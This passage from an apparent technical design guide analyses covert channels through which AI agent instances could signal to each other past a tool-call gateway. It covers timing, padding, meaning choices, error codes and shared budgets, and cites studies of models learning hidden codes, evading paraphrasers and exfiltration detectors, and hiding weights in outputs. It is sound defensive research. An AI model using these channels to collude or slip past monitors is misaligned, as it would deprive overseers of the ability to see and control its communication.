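The timing of calls is harder to control than their spelling. Cock, Ge and colleagues studied seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel. They note that a well-designed kernel can provably eliminate channels that work through stored data, but timing channels are still beyond formal analysis and have to be measured. They collected 2,000 hours of observations for two timing channels.

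If a receiver can distinguish call times a tenth of a second apart, a ten-second window contains 100 possible times, so the timing of one call can carry log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits. Doubling the receiver's precision adds one bit. The agent can influence the timing without a clock, because reasoning for longer before a call delays it.

The gateway can add a random delay to each call, hold each call until the next tick of a time grid, or release calls at a fixed pace, one per slot. The table assumes that the agent makes one call in each ten-second window.

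| Measure | Moments the receiver can tell apart | Bits | Average added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.64 | 0 s |
| Random delay of up to 1 s | At least 10 | At least 3.32 | 0.5 s |
| Rounding to a 1 s grid | 10 | 3.32 | 0.5 s |
| One release every 10 s | 1 | 0 | 5 s |

A random delay gives limited protection, because calls a full second apart remain distinguishable if the delay is always shorter than a second. Rounding call times also leaves room for signals, since the agent can still choose the tick. In Metere's tests, part of the channel stayed open after rounding, but none of it did after paced release.

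Combining noise with rounding can also limit the capacity of a timing channel. *Delays and the Capacity of Continuous-time Channels* (2011) analyzes a queue that holds everything it receives during a long interval and releases most of it at the end. If random errors then affect the output, the capacity stays below a fixed limit, however finely the sender divides time.

Some systems can avoid the delay. An agent that reads a log hours later knows the time of a call only from its timestamp, so the gateway can carry out the call immediately and round the timestamp. File creation times need rounding too. Rounding doesn't work against an instance that watches the folder as files appear. It also makes debugging harder, but the operator can keep the exact times in the same private store as the original calls.

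### Empty slots

Sending calls only at fixed intervals stops the agent from choosing exactly when each call goes out, but it can still choose whether to have a call ready for each slot. An observer can tell a slot with a call from an empty one, so each slot can carry one bit. With slots of T seconds, this allows at most 1/T bits per second, or 360 bits per hour for ten-second slots.

Shorter time slots let an agent signal more through the timing of its calls, but limiting the number of calls reduces how much it can signal. Over ten one-second slots, an agent that must make exactly one call can signal 3.32 bits, while an agent that may call or not call in each slot can signal 10 bits. Over an hour of 360 ten-second slots, a limit of 20 calls reduces the total from 360 bits to about 108. If the gateway holds all the calls and releases them together at the end of the hour, only their number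 can still vary, from 0 to 20, and the total falls to log₂ 21 = 4.39 bits.

To remove the last bit per slot, the gateway has to fill empty slots with dummy calls that the receiver can't distinguish from real ones. This is fairly easy for reads. Fetching a public page again changes nothing, though it uses bandwidth and may count toward a usage limit. It is much harder for tools with side effects: a dummy `save_report` creates a file, a dummy email reaches somebody, and a dummy payment moves money. The tool could ignore calls marked as dummies, which would hide the empty slot from someone watching encrypted traffic, but not from the tool or from an agent that lists the folder and finds no new file. Metere leaves dummy traffic off by default because it is intrusive.

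### The NRL Pump

Computer security researchers worked on this problem in the early 1990s. A low-security system had to send messages to a high-security one, and no information was supposed to flow back. The low system needed acknowledgments to know whether its messages had arrived, but a malicious program on the high side could signal by varying how long the acknowledgments took.

Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, first calculated how much such a program could send. Let θ be the shortest possible acknowledgment time. If the program chooses between waiting θ and 2θ, the number of different sequences that last a time t is

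N(t) = N(t − θ) + N(t − 2θ).

The Fibonacci numbers follow the same rule, so the capacity is log₂((1 + √5)/2)/θ, or about 0.69/θ. If the program may wait any multiple of θ, the capacity rises to 1/θ. This is the one bit per slot found above, because choosing how many slots to wait is the same as deciding in each slot whether to act.

The Pump is a buffer between the low and high systems that can hold n messages. It acknowledges a message once the message is in the buffer, so the low system no longer waits directly for the high one. But if the high system is slow, the buffer fills up and the low system can observe the high system's delays again. The Pump therefore adds a random delay to each acknowledgment. It sets the average so that acknowledgments take about as long as the high system's recent responses, which slows the low system down before the buffer fills. In normal use, this barely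 reduces performance.

The Pump lowers the worst-case bound from 1/O to 1/(nO) bits per clock tick, where O is the fixed overhead of an acknowledgment and n is the number of messages the buffer can hold. A 100-message buffer lowers the bound by a factor of 100. Kang and Moskowitz based this bound on three ways to exploit the Pump. For the third, which manipulates the average, they offered a judgment instead of a full analysis.

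The distribution of the random delay also matters. Kang and Moskowitz rejected a uniform delay because it has a maximum, and a program that waits longer than the maximum can signal without any noise. They chose an exponential distribution, which has no upper limit and is easy to analyze. Work by Anantharam and Verdú also supports this choice. According to *Quantifying the Information Leakage in Timing Side Channels in Deterministic Work-Conserving Schedulers* (2014), they showed that the timing capacity of a single-user queue is lowest when its service times are exponential.

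*Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* (2011) showed that a specific signaling scheme can keep sending bits reliably forever if the random delay has a maximum, but can get only a finite number through if it doesn't. As Kang and Moskowitz acknowledged, the low system can't wait indefinitely in practice, so the delay needs a maximum. A real Pump therefore slows the channel but doesn't close it.

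Ogurtsov, Orman and colleagues found the Pump very hard to analyze. In *Experimental Results of Covert Channel Limitation in One-Way Communication Systems*, a talk from the 1990s, they proposed a Quantized Pump that passes exactly one bit back every T seconds, which fixes the capacity at 1/T bits per second. The low side raises or lowers its sending rate according to this bit. Three versions of the rule reached 100%, 90% and 45% of the throughput of an ordinary buffer. The fastest version needed the most memory. Its maximum buffer size grew with the square of the top sending rate, while the slowest version's grew in proportion to that rate.

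In an agent system, the Pump applies most directly to replies. A tool that is itself an AI agent can signal to its caller by varying how long it takes to answer. For calls such as `save_report`, whose result the caller doesn't need, a gateway can hide most of that variation by acknowledging the call on its own schedule.

### Predicting when the answer is due

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a mitigator that wraps a system and delays its outputs to limit how much information their timing can carry. The designer can choose any limit, but a lower one reduces performance more.

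A follow-up by the same three researchers, Zhang, Askarov and Myers, in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*, explains how this works for web services:

1. The mitigator predicts how long each type of request will take, using only public information.
2. If the answer is ready early, the mitigator holds it until the predicted time. The receiver then learns nothing from the delay.
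3. If the answer is late, the prediction was wrong and the receiver learns something. The mitigator then doubles the predicted time and starts a new schedule.

Because the predictions double, they soon exceed the longest time a request can take, so there can be only a few mistakes. A "grace period" gives each request type l mistakes that slow down only that type. After that, its predictions depend on the mistakes of all types. For M requests of R types and a longest processing time T, the leakage in bits is at most

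log₂(M + 1) × ((R − 1)(l + 1) + log₂(T + 1) + 1).

Leakage grows with the logarithm of the number of requests. In a test on a web page that triggered 49 requests, sorting them into seven types added about 30% to the latency and kept the leakage below 850 bits for 100,000 requests. By comparison, the total would be 664,000 bits if each request could carry 6.64 bits through its timing. With two types, the formula gives a bound of about 250 bits, but the latency almost tripled. Treating each of the 49 addresses as its own type raised the bound to about 4,900 bits, and the page was not noticeably faster than with seven types.

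A gateway can use this method for a tool's replies and for calls that directly follow a user's message. It doesn't help when an agent acts on its own initiative, because the analysis treats the times of incoming requests as public, and the agent would choose those times.

*Mirage* shows that allowing a few exceptions can greatly shorten the waits that a timing defense causes. When it delayed every answer that the server could have given quickly, ordinary users waited 476 milliseconds for such answers. When it let a small number through undelayed, they waited 44 milliseconds, and the attack still did no better than its 12.5% baseline. But a sender could use an undelayed answer as a signal, so a gateway should grant exceptions only by rules that the agent can't influence.

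### Size

The length of a canonical call can also reveal something about its content. The arguments of the finished `save_report` have 48 possible values and six possible lengths, from 82 to 87 characters, mostly because `low`, `high` and `normal` differ in length. Someone who sees only encrypted traffic can therefore learn up to 2.58 bits about the arguments from their length. If the gateway pads the arguments to 128 bytes, all calls have the same length and the observer learns nothing from it. Padding makes a typical call about 50% longer, which hardly matters at this size.

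For long texts, the choice of block size involves a real trade-off. The table assumes reports of 1 to 65,536 bytes.

| Padding rule | Visible lengths | Bits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65,536 | 16 | None |
| Up to the next multiple of 4,096 bytes | 16 | 4 | At most 4,095 extra bytes |
| Up to the next power of two, at least 4,096 bytes | 5 | 2.32 | Almost twice the size at worst, for texts over 4,096 bytes |
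| Always 65,536 bytes | 1 | 0 | 32 times the size, for a text of 2,048 bytes |

The gateway must choose the padding, because an agent that chose it could use it as a free-text field. A call of 86 bytes in a 128-byte block has 42 bytes of padding, which could carry up to 336 bits, about 60 times as much as the arguments. The agent must not choose the number of blocks either. Padding hides length only from observers who can't see where the content ends, so an agent that can open a report file can still tell how long the report is.

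Padding of random length is weaker than padding to a fixed size. *Whisper Leak* (2025) trained classifiers to recognize the topic of encrypted chatbot conversations from packet sizes and timing. On a model that was unusually resistant to the defenses, random padding lowered one classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect. Sending tokens in groups of five lowered a similar score by 3.5 percentage points, and adding dummy packets lowered it by 4.8. Grouping worked much better for most other models, and *Whisper Leak* concludes that random padding probably removes the practical risk for now. Those conversations leaked by accident, but a cooperating sender can choose lengths that differ by more than the random padding varies.

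### AgenticOS as a worked design

*AgenticOS* combines several of these measures. The agent runs in an isolated "capsule" with no direct access to files or the network. Before starting, it must declare what it will need, including destinations and request rates. It then submits structured requests to a component called the Logic Shutter, which checks them against the declaration. A separate gateway carries out the requests. Underneath, a small kernel allots processor time in fixed slices, which limits the kind of signaling through machine load that Lampson described.

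The design lists four channels that remain, along with measures to narrow them:

| Remaining channel | Measure in *AgenticOS* | What the agent can still choose |
|---|---|---|
| Time between calls | The Logic Shutter groups external requests into fixed time windows | Which window, and how many calls are in it |
| Length of outputs | The gateway sends fixed-size blocks and fills the last one with random data | The number of blocks |
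| Whether to call at all | Rate limits and budgets | Whether to use the budget, and when |
| Choice among acceptable contents | Fixed schemas, lists of values and templates | Any value the template allows |

Grouping requests into windows is faster than releasing one per slot, because a burst of calls can go out together. But if an agent can make up to five calls per window, the number it makes can carry log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, compared with 1 bit for a slot that holds at most one call. The window also needs a fixed sorting rule, because the order of five calls could otherwise carry up to 6.91 more bits.

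*AgenticOS* describes a conceptual architecture and reports no measurements of remaining capacity or speed. It warns that each request may pass through several components, which takes longer than an ordinary system call, and that fixed windows may add further delay. A designer can start from its list but has to measure remaining capacity and speed on the actual system.

### Interactive and background agents

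How much delay is acceptable depends mainly on whether somebody is waiting for the agent.

| Measure | Average added delay | Other cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting in windows of W seconds | W/2 | Errors may reach the agent late |
| Merging split calls | Up to the length of the window | One bad record can hold up the others |
| Random delay of up to D seconds | D/2, if all delays are equally likely | None |
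| Rounding to a grid of G seconds | G/2 | None |
| One call per slot of T seconds | T/2, plus any time in the queue | At most one call every T seconds |
| Filling empty slots | None beyond the pacing | A dummy call for each empty slot |
| Padding to a fixed size | Very small for short calls | Extra traffic |

A background agent can usually wait for its calls to run. If it prepares reports overnight, the gateway can collect its calls, merge and sort them, and release them at a set hour. This works only if the agent doesn't need the results of those calls to continue its work. With a limit of 20 calls, the number of calls can still carry up to 4.39 bits per night.

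An interactive agent can't wait for long time slots, and even short ones add up. Ten calls in two-second slots take 18 seconds from the first to the last. The designer can avoid most of this delay by pacing only the calls that other instances can see. Searches and other private reads can run at full speed, with their log entries sorted and their timestamps rounded afterwards. The gateway can acknowledge a `save_report` call and then hold it until its slot, so the user doesn't have to wait. Sorting parallel calls adds little delay if they arrive together, and padding short calls adds almost none, so both are worth doing even for a chat assistant.

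Predicted release times work better than fixed slots when the user needs the result of a visible call immediately, as with a message to another agent that has to reply. The latency then depends on how regular the calls are, and the designer can limit the remaining signal by capping the number of such calls per task.

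## Choices of meaning that a format cannot remove

A strict schema and a normalizer leave one spelling for each meaning, but the agent still chooses the meaning. If M different calls would all satisfy the task, the choice among them can carry up to log₂ M bits. For example, if the user doesn't care about a report's priority, the choice among the three priorities in `save_report` can still carry the 1.58 bits calculated earlier. Over 300 calls, that is 475 bits, or about 59 characters of text.

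Free text leaves far more room for hidden signals, because each sentence with two acceptable versions adds another bit. In a small test by Dineen and colleagues, a sender model saw one of four secret values and chose one of four summaries of a public report to send to a receiver model. All four summaries were faithful, so checking them against the report would not reveal the signal. The models started without an agreed code, and after each round they learned only whether the receiver had guessed the secret correctly. After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

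The choice between actions can also carry information, even if the agent isn't trying to signal. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) set up a web page that offered an agent four links on different subtopics. When the agent followed a link, the site's owner could infer which subtopic the agent's user wanted to know about, and was right 93.8% of the time. If the errors are evenly spread, that amounts to 1.57 of a possible 2 bits. They also tested signals based on the number, order and timing of requests, which were less reliable, at 73.5%, 67.9% and 58.6% respectively.

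### The limit set by uncertainty

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) states a general limit on hidden messages. If the receiver always decodes the message correctly, the message can't contain more information than the entropy of the outputs that carry it. Otherwise, the outputs would compress the message below its entropy, which Shannon proved impossible.

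How much a call can reveal depends on what the observer already knows. If X is the call and K is everything the observer already knows, the call can carry at most H(X | K) bits, the uncertainty about X that remains given K. This is zero if K determines X, so an observer who knows the task learns nothing new from a field that the task settles. An observer who doesn't know the task may still learn something about it from that field, even if the agent had no choice about what to put there. The website owner in the experiment by Liang and colleagues was an observer of this second kind.

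Detection offers no comparable guarantee. Rinberg and colleagues restate a 2002 theorem by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, which assumes only that basic cryptography works. Under that assumption, for any efficient detector, some method can hide messages using nearly all the unpredictability of ordinary output while triggering hardly more alarms than innocent output. The method may need an impractical amount of computation, so the theorem doesn't show that today's models can evade every detector. But a designer who wants a firm limit on hidden messages has to reduce the unpredictability of the output.

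### Tailor's protocol

Tailor proposes a protocol, CLBC, that tries to do this for messages between agents. On each turn, the agent's software submits an envelope containing everything the agent emits, from the message text to the timing. A verifier puts the envelope into canonical form and runs six checks. If any check fails, the verifier rejects the envelope with a code that identifies the check. Only accepted envelopes enter the shared transcript.

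| Check | What the verifier confirms | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The envelope refers to the current version of the rules | Switching to looser rules |
| Seed | Random values come from a public schedule | Drawing again until a convenient value comes up |
| Chain | The envelope contains a digest of the transcript so far | Altering or replacing earlier messages |
| Latent | The intended meaning fits a small schema | Expressing meanings that the schema doesn't list |
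| Canonical fields | Metadata, tool calls and actions are in standard form | Signaling through order, aliases or number formats |
| Proof | A cryptographic proof or hardware attestation links the message to the permitted inputs | Producing the message in some other way |

The latent check applies to a short structured statement of what the agent means, such as an action, a priority and a status. Software turns this statement into text by a fixed rule, so the agent doesn't choose the wording. For a sales report, the rule could be a template that fills in the month and the percentage from the data.

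**The upper bound.** Let S be the hidden state that the agents want to share, T the accepted transcript, A the permitted task information and R the public randomness. Zₜ is the statement of meaning on turn t, and Cₜ is A and R together with all earlier accepted envelopes. Tailor proves that

I(S; T | A, R) ≤ Σₜ I(S; Zₜ | Cₜ) + Σₜ Lₜ.

The first sum is the leakage through meaning. In the second, Lₜ is the designer's declared allowance for channels the verifier doesn't fully close, such as timing, tool calls, tokenization and effects on the environment. The proof divides the total leakage into one term per turn. An envelope can't reveal more than the variables that determine it, so each turn's leakage is at most what Zₜ and the unclosed channels reveal together.

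The first sum would be zero if software computed Zₜ only from permitted information and public randomness. It becomes positive when the agent can choose among meanings.

The bound depends on three assumptions: no message bypasses the verifier, the rule that writes the text is deterministic, and the declared allowances are high enough. The theorem does not help with the third. If a designer allows 0.5 bits per turn for timing but the agent can send 3, the declared total is 2.5 bits per turn too low.

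If the policy allows M meanings and the agents can use them to encode equally likely hidden states with almost no decoding errors, the leakage through meaning is at least about log₂ M bits per turn. Canonical fields, proofs and digests don't reduce this figure, because each of the M meanings passes all six checks. Tailor concludes that the designer must add a tie-break rule or declare a larger allowance.

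### What Tailor measured

Tailor tested several defenses with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which are much less capable than current agents. Its main measure, decoder advantage, is how much more often a trained decoder identifies the hidden state than it would by always guessing the most likely state.

| Defense | Decoder advantage | Exact task success |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw messages) | 0.315 | 62.5% |
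| Recording messages for later audit | 0.315 | 62.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 0.241 | 59.7% |
| Sanitizing | 0.181 | 74.8% |
| Overseer that applies fixed rules | 0.000 | 68.8% |
| Schema only | 0.000 | 83.3% |

Recording messages made no difference because an audit happens after the receiver has read them. A schema alone eliminated the measured signal and gave the best task results, which is encouraging for designers who can't use the full protocol. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because a decoder advantage of zero means only that this decoder found nothing in these messages. A better sender or decoder might still use the choices of meaning that the schema allows. Since the schema alone already scored zero, the comparison also can't show whether the proofs add protection.

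The advantage was 0.345 for planning and for negotiation, 0.131 for tool use, 0.036 for group decisions and 0.024 for summarization. Tailor attributes the leakage in planning and tool use to the many acceptable alternatives those tasks allow. That fits planning, but summaries also have many acceptable versions and leaked almost nothing. In the experiments by Dineen and colleagues, a stronger model communicated very well through summaries, so the low figure for summarization probably reflects the models and the method of attack. A designer shouldn't treat summaries as safe because of it.

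Tailor also built an adaptive attacker that searches for good signaling strategies. It tries transformations from a fixed pool, scores each for leakage, usefulness and stealth, and favors those that score well. Its best decoder advantage was 0.05, and a separate "leakage proxy" peaked at 2.585 bits.

These two figures can't both describe what a receiver recovered. The second equals log₂ 6, the capacity of a free choice among six options. A receiver that read such a choice without error would have an advantage of 0.83, because guessing is right one time in six. The proxy may therefore measure how much information the options could carry, while the advantage measures how much of that capacity the attacker used. On that reading, the search found no good way to use capacity that was still there. The minimum effort in the reported runs was 60 training steps and 15 strategies, and the attacker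 was a search program, not a pair of language models that could invent their own convention. For a worst-case estimate, 2.585 bits per turn is the safer figure.

Producing a proof on every turn took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn, so ten calls in a row would take more than four and a half minutes. That delay could be acceptable for an agent running overnight, but not for a chat assistant. Tailor's faster mode produces a proof on about every sixth turn and adds a median of 0.327 milliseconds to each of the other turns. The verifier still runs its other checks on every turn.

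For deployments with confidential rules, Tailor proposes that outsiders audit randomly chosen records. If a fraction f of the records is invalid, checking m records finds at least one invalid record with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ. With 1% invalid records and 300 checks, that probability is about 95%. Such an audit can expose cheating only after the signal has arrived.

### Letting a public rule choose

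A tie-break rule takes the choice among acceptable calls away from the agent. For the three priorities, it could work as follows:

1. The gateway lists the acceptable calls and sorts them by their canonical text.
2. It takes a number from a public source of randomness, such as a service that publishes unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule.
3. It divides the number by the length of the list and uses the remainder to pick a call.

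Anyone who knows the list and the number can repeat the calculation. The call then tells them nothing new, so its capacity is zero.

A simpler rule, always taking the first call on the list, would also remove the choice, but the agent could predict the result and may be able to steer it by changing the list. Every such report would also get the same priority. A random number that becomes public only after the list is final avoids both problems. The gateway must also fix in advance which number applies to which call. Otherwise, an agent that wants `high` can abandon the call and retry until a suitable number comes up, which takes three attempts on average.

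The hard part is deciding which calls belong on the list. If the agent writes the list, it can submit only one entry and so choose freely again. If other instances can see the list, it could carry log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, because three priorities allow seven non-empty lists. That is more than the 1.58 bits the rule was supposed to remove.

The list therefore has to come from someone the designer trusts. For `save_report`, the tool's definition could state that monthly reports have low or normal priority. The gateway would then pick one, so the agent wouldn't fill in the field. This is Lampson's masking again, which works for fields with few values, but nobody can list every acceptable report in advance. Another model could judge which drafts are acceptable, but its judgments are also choices. Tailor assumes that the policy defines the valid alternatives, and suggests forcing a tie-break or rejecting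 the message if the estimated number of alternatives exceeds a budget.

A random choice is also harmful unless the options are equally good. If sales have collapsed, the report probably deserves high priority, and a rule that ignores the agent's judgment may give it a low one. Users employ agents partly to make judgments that nobody can predict, and those are the judgments that leave an observer uncertain. Tie-break rules are therefore most useful for choices that don't matter to the user.

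When an agent only reads data, the gateway can sometimes avoid the choice by fetching every option. Liang and colleagues propose a defense that downloads a fixed amount of material without regard to the user's private information and lets the agent choose from the local copy. It lowered an attacker's F1 score for reconstructing users' questions from 0.89 to 0.39, while four existing defenses, including Costa and colleagues' FIDES, changed the score by less than 0.03. F1 penalizes both missed items and wrong guesses, and equals 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The same approach doesn't work for actions with side effects, because a gateway can't save the report at all three priorities to hide which one the agent preferred.

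### Rewriting by a second model

If nobody can list the acceptable texts, a second model can paraphrase the agent's text. This disturbs signals in the wording, but a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning and any signal the meaning carries.

In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of paraphrasing. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated whether the applicant was English or Welsh, using six kinds of signal. They measured how often a trained reader still made the decision the signal called for after paraphrasing. Guessing would be right about half the time.

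| Where the signal is | Original summary | Light paraphrase | Heavy paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100% | 96–100% | 61–74% |
| Word choice and grammar | 100% | 50–84% | 38–52% |
| Meaning | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |

The heavy paraphrase weakened signals in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of 16% of the summaries, compared with 3% for the light one. In one case it relabeled annual expenses as monthly without changing the amount, a twelvefold error. When Anwar and colleagues heavily paraphrased summaries that had no hidden signal, the share of bad applications that a model correctly rejected fell from 67% to 59%, because the new text often omitted or softened unfavorable details.

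In other experiments too, paraphrasing reduced hidden signals without eliminating them. In *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (2026), a model hid one of eight colors in each sentence of a text. Paraphrasing reduced the capacity from about 39 to 14 bits per kilobyte. *Conceptual Steganography* (2026) compared signals carried by keywords with signals carried by the kind of reasoning a model used in its working. After paraphrasing, the reasoning signals were easier to recover than the keyword signals in every combination of model and dataset, by 35.8 percentage points in one case.

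Senders and receivers can also adapt to paraphrasing. In a second experiment by Dineen and colleagues, the sender wrote its own updates about a security incident. After 60 rounds, the receiver identified the secret in 98.8% of cases. Paraphrasing the final messages reduced this to 45%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. In three new games with paraphrasing from the first message onward, the pairs learned more slowly but finished at 75%, 87.5% and 87.5%. Testing a paraphraser only on an established code therefore overestimates the protection it gives.

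For `save_report`, a paraphraser can rewrite the stored report but has to keep the priority unchanged and should preserve which facts the report mentions. Paraphrasing works best as an additional measure for text that no template can produce. The paraphrasing model may also hide signals of its own.

### Recomputing the output

Software selects a model's tokens using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. If an operator records the seed, a trusted computer running the same model on the same input should be able to reproduce the output. Any difference suggests that someone changed the output or chose it in another way.

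Rinberg and colleagues designed such a check against a different threat, in which an attacker controls the server that runs a model and hides the model's weights in its answers. The system has three steps:

1. A trusted log records every input, output and seed.
2. A separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the outputs. It already has the full text, so it can check all the tokens in one pass, which is much faster than generating them one by one.
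3. Security staff investigate outputs that differ too much from the expected ones.

Even honest servers don't reproduce outputs exactly. Computers round intermediate results, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and on a graphics processor that order can change with the workload. When two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one is chosen. Rinberg and colleagues found that this affected only about 2% of tokens. An attacker can hide a message in these cases by choosing whichever token encodes it.

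In *DiFR* (2025), the verifier tests statistically whether numerical noise alone can explain the differences, or whether the provider used another model, precision or sampling setting. Rinberg and colleagues use a similar score to decide which tokens are plausible at each position, and the number of plausible tokens limits how much an attacker can send there.

Rinberg and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check reduced the information an attacker could send to less than 0.5% of the unchecked amount. Stealing a one-terabyte model through 1,000 gigabytes of daily traffic would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 10⁻² in one place and as 10⁻²% in another, a hundredfold difference. Under extra assumptions, including that the receiver doesn't know the seed, the paper's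 theoretical limit is slightly more than 0.02 bits per token, or about 10 bits for a 500-token report.

Rinberg and colleagues (2025) left open how to combine suspicious tokens from many responses. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tested the simplest policy, which raises an alarm at the first token that the 2025 method classes as dangerous. In tests against an attacker without the seed, this policy missed every attack and raised a false alarm in every honest run. The attacker chose only likely tokens, which the method didn't class as dangerous, while numerical noise in honest runs sometimes produced less likely tokens that set off the alarm.

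Their own method accumulates evidence from whole responses. For each response, it records whether any token differs from the expected one even though the expected token had a clear lead. Numerical noise rarely causes such a mismatch. The evidence starts at 1, and after each response the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ(A − q),

where A is 1 if there was a mismatch of this kind and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses have one, and λ controls how strongly the evidence reacts. The monitor sets λ before it sees the response. For an honest server, the factor is at most 1 on average, so the chance that the evidence ever reaches 200 is at most 1/200, or 0.5%, however long the monitor runs. Allowing another 0.5% for errors in estimating q gives a limit of 1% on false alarms. The full method averages seven such measures, each with a different definition of a clear lead.

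In all 1,000 resampled runs on each of four models, this method detected an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses. An attacker who knows the seed can restrict itself to near-ties. On Qwen3-32B, the method always caught such an attacker sending 0.0258 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it never caught one sending 0.0304 bits per token within 250 responses. Those responses averaged about 280 tokens, so the attacker could send roughly 2,100 bits undetected. That is far too little to steal a model but enough for a password or a short instruction. The guarantee against false alarms also assumes that the prompts, the model and the serving software stay the same as during calibration.

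Rinberg and colleagues suggest a tie-break that would leave less room for hidden signals. If several tokens are plausible, the server picks one by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. The verifier can recompute the list of plausible tokens, which it can't do for a list of acceptable reports.

Recomputation can catch software that alters a tool call after the model has written it. It can also catch software that generates several calls with different seeds and keeps the one that carries a message, if the gateway assigns the seed in advance. Recomputation requires the model's weights, so a customer who uses a closed model through its provider's interface can't run the check independently.

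Recomputation doesn't catch a convention that the model has learned. Suppose an agent has learned from earlier exchanges that `high` means another instance should approve a change, and chooses `high` for that reason. The verifier runs the same model on the same history with the same seed and also gets `high`, so the call passes. Rinberg and colleagues likewise exclude cases in which revealing the weights is the model's intended behavior. The models that Dineen and colleagues tested had fixed parameters and built their codes entirely from the history of the game, which a verifier would also give the model. The uncertainty limit still holds because the receiver doesn't know the sender's secret and can't predict the call. The verifier can reproduce the call because it has the sender's full input, including the secret.

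## Keeping the normalizer from carrying signals itself

A normalizer removes hidden signals from the text of a call, but it also accepts or rejects calls, reports errors, takes time and writes log entries. Other AI instances may see all of this, so the agent can signal to them by influencing what the normalizer does, for example by writing an invalid call on purpose. If the normalizer makes choices that the call doesn't determine, anyone who controls those choices can also signal through them.

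One condition addresses both dangers. Let V be everything other instances can observe after an agent submits a call, including the forwarded text, any error, the time of release and the log entry. V should depend only on the meaning of the call and should be the same for every call the gateway rejects. A canonical form ensures this for the forwarded text, but the rest of V needs its own rules.

### Errors and retries

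Even if the task determines all five fields of the finished `save_report`, so that only one call is correct, the agent can still deliberately submit an invalid call and have it rejected. If the gateway reports which of six checks failed, as Tailor's verifier does, the agent can choose among seven outcomes, which are acceptance and six error codes. Each attempt can then carry up to log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits. If the gateway returns one generic error instead, there are only two outcomes and the limit is 1 bit.

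Retries multiply the outcomes. The table assumes that the agent keeps trying until the call succeeds or its attempts run out.

| What other instances see | Outcomes | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, six error codes | 7 | 2.81 |
| One attempt, one generic error | 2 | 1 |
| Up to three attempts, six error codes | 259 | 8.02 |
| Up to three attempts, one generic error | 4 | 2 |
| Only the final result of up to three attempts | 2 | 1 |

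The 259 outcomes are the 1 + 6 + 36 ways to succeed after zero, one or two failures, plus the 216 ways to fail three times. Three attempts with visible error codes can therefore carry more than the 5.58 bits in the arguments themselves. In the fourth row, an agent that can also give up after one or two failures has six outcomes instead of four, or 2.58 bits.

A limit on attempts per call doesn't limit the whole session. An agent that makes 300 calls, each with one attempt and one generic error, can send 300 bits through its pattern of rejections. If the gateway ends the session at the third rejection, the number of possible patterns is

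1 + 300 + C(300, 2) + C(300, 3) = 4,500,251,

which is 22.1 bits. Ending the session at the first rejection leaves 301 patterns, or 8.23 bits, but also stops an honest agent after a single mistake.

Errors can also pass information to the agent that made the call. If an error depends only on the call and the public schema, the agent could have worked it out alone. But errors like "that name is taken" and "the shared limit has been reached" depend on what other agents did. The gateway should avoid the shared state behind such errors where it can, and return the generic error where it can't.

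### Time, memory and logs

An agent can make the normalizer work longer by filling the raw call with spaces that it then removes. If processing takes anywhere from 1 to 16 milliseconds and an observer can distinguish single milliseconds, the delay can carry 4 bits. The gateway should therefore limit the length of raw calls and release every result at a fixed interval after the call arrives, set above the longest normal processing time. If the normalizer hasn't finished by then, the gateway returns the generic error. This removes only the timing variation that the gateway adds. The agent can still signal by choosing when to call, so its calls still need pacing.

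A gateway may cache the results of earlier calls to save work. If repeated calls return faster than new ones, a second agent can submit a call and tell from its speed whether someone has already sent it. Each cached entry can therefore carry one bit. Giving each agent a separate cache removes this channel. Releasing results at a fixed time also hides the difference in speed, and the cache still saves computation, although repeated calls no longer return faster.

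**Budgets.** Suppose ten agents share a limit of 100 calls per minute, and each can see how many calls are left. One agent's use of the budget can carry up to log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits per minute to the others. Giving each agent its own ten calls removes this channel, but the other agents can't use an idle agent's leftover calls.

When the runtime names files using a counter shared by all agents, the names also carry signals between agents. An agent that gets the names `0041` and `0045` for two consecutive files knows that other agents saved three files between them. Numbering files separately within each task avoids this.

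Companies that connect secret and less secret networks face the same problem. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) describes an appliance that stores no state about the data it processes. It can start a separate process for each item, which clears the memory and prevents one item from affecting the next. The brochure presents this as protection against a lasting compromise, but in a normalizer it would also prevent one tool call from leaving a trace for a later one.

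**Logs.** The text of rejected calls, like the original text of accepted calls, should go in a store that agents cannot access. The log that agents can read should show only the generic error. Everfox takes a similar precaution by putting log data from the less trusted side through the same processing as business data before it reaches the more trusted side.

If an AI monitor has to read the raw log, it should run in isolation and return only a yes-or-no verdict to a human reviewer, so that it can pass on at most one bit per verdict.

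### Choices that the normalizer makes

**Random choices.** Sorting the fields of a call is safer than shuffling them. Both hide the order the agent chose, but anyone who controls the shuffle of five fields can send up to 6.91 bits per call, and shuffled fields are as hard to audit as shuffled batches of calls.

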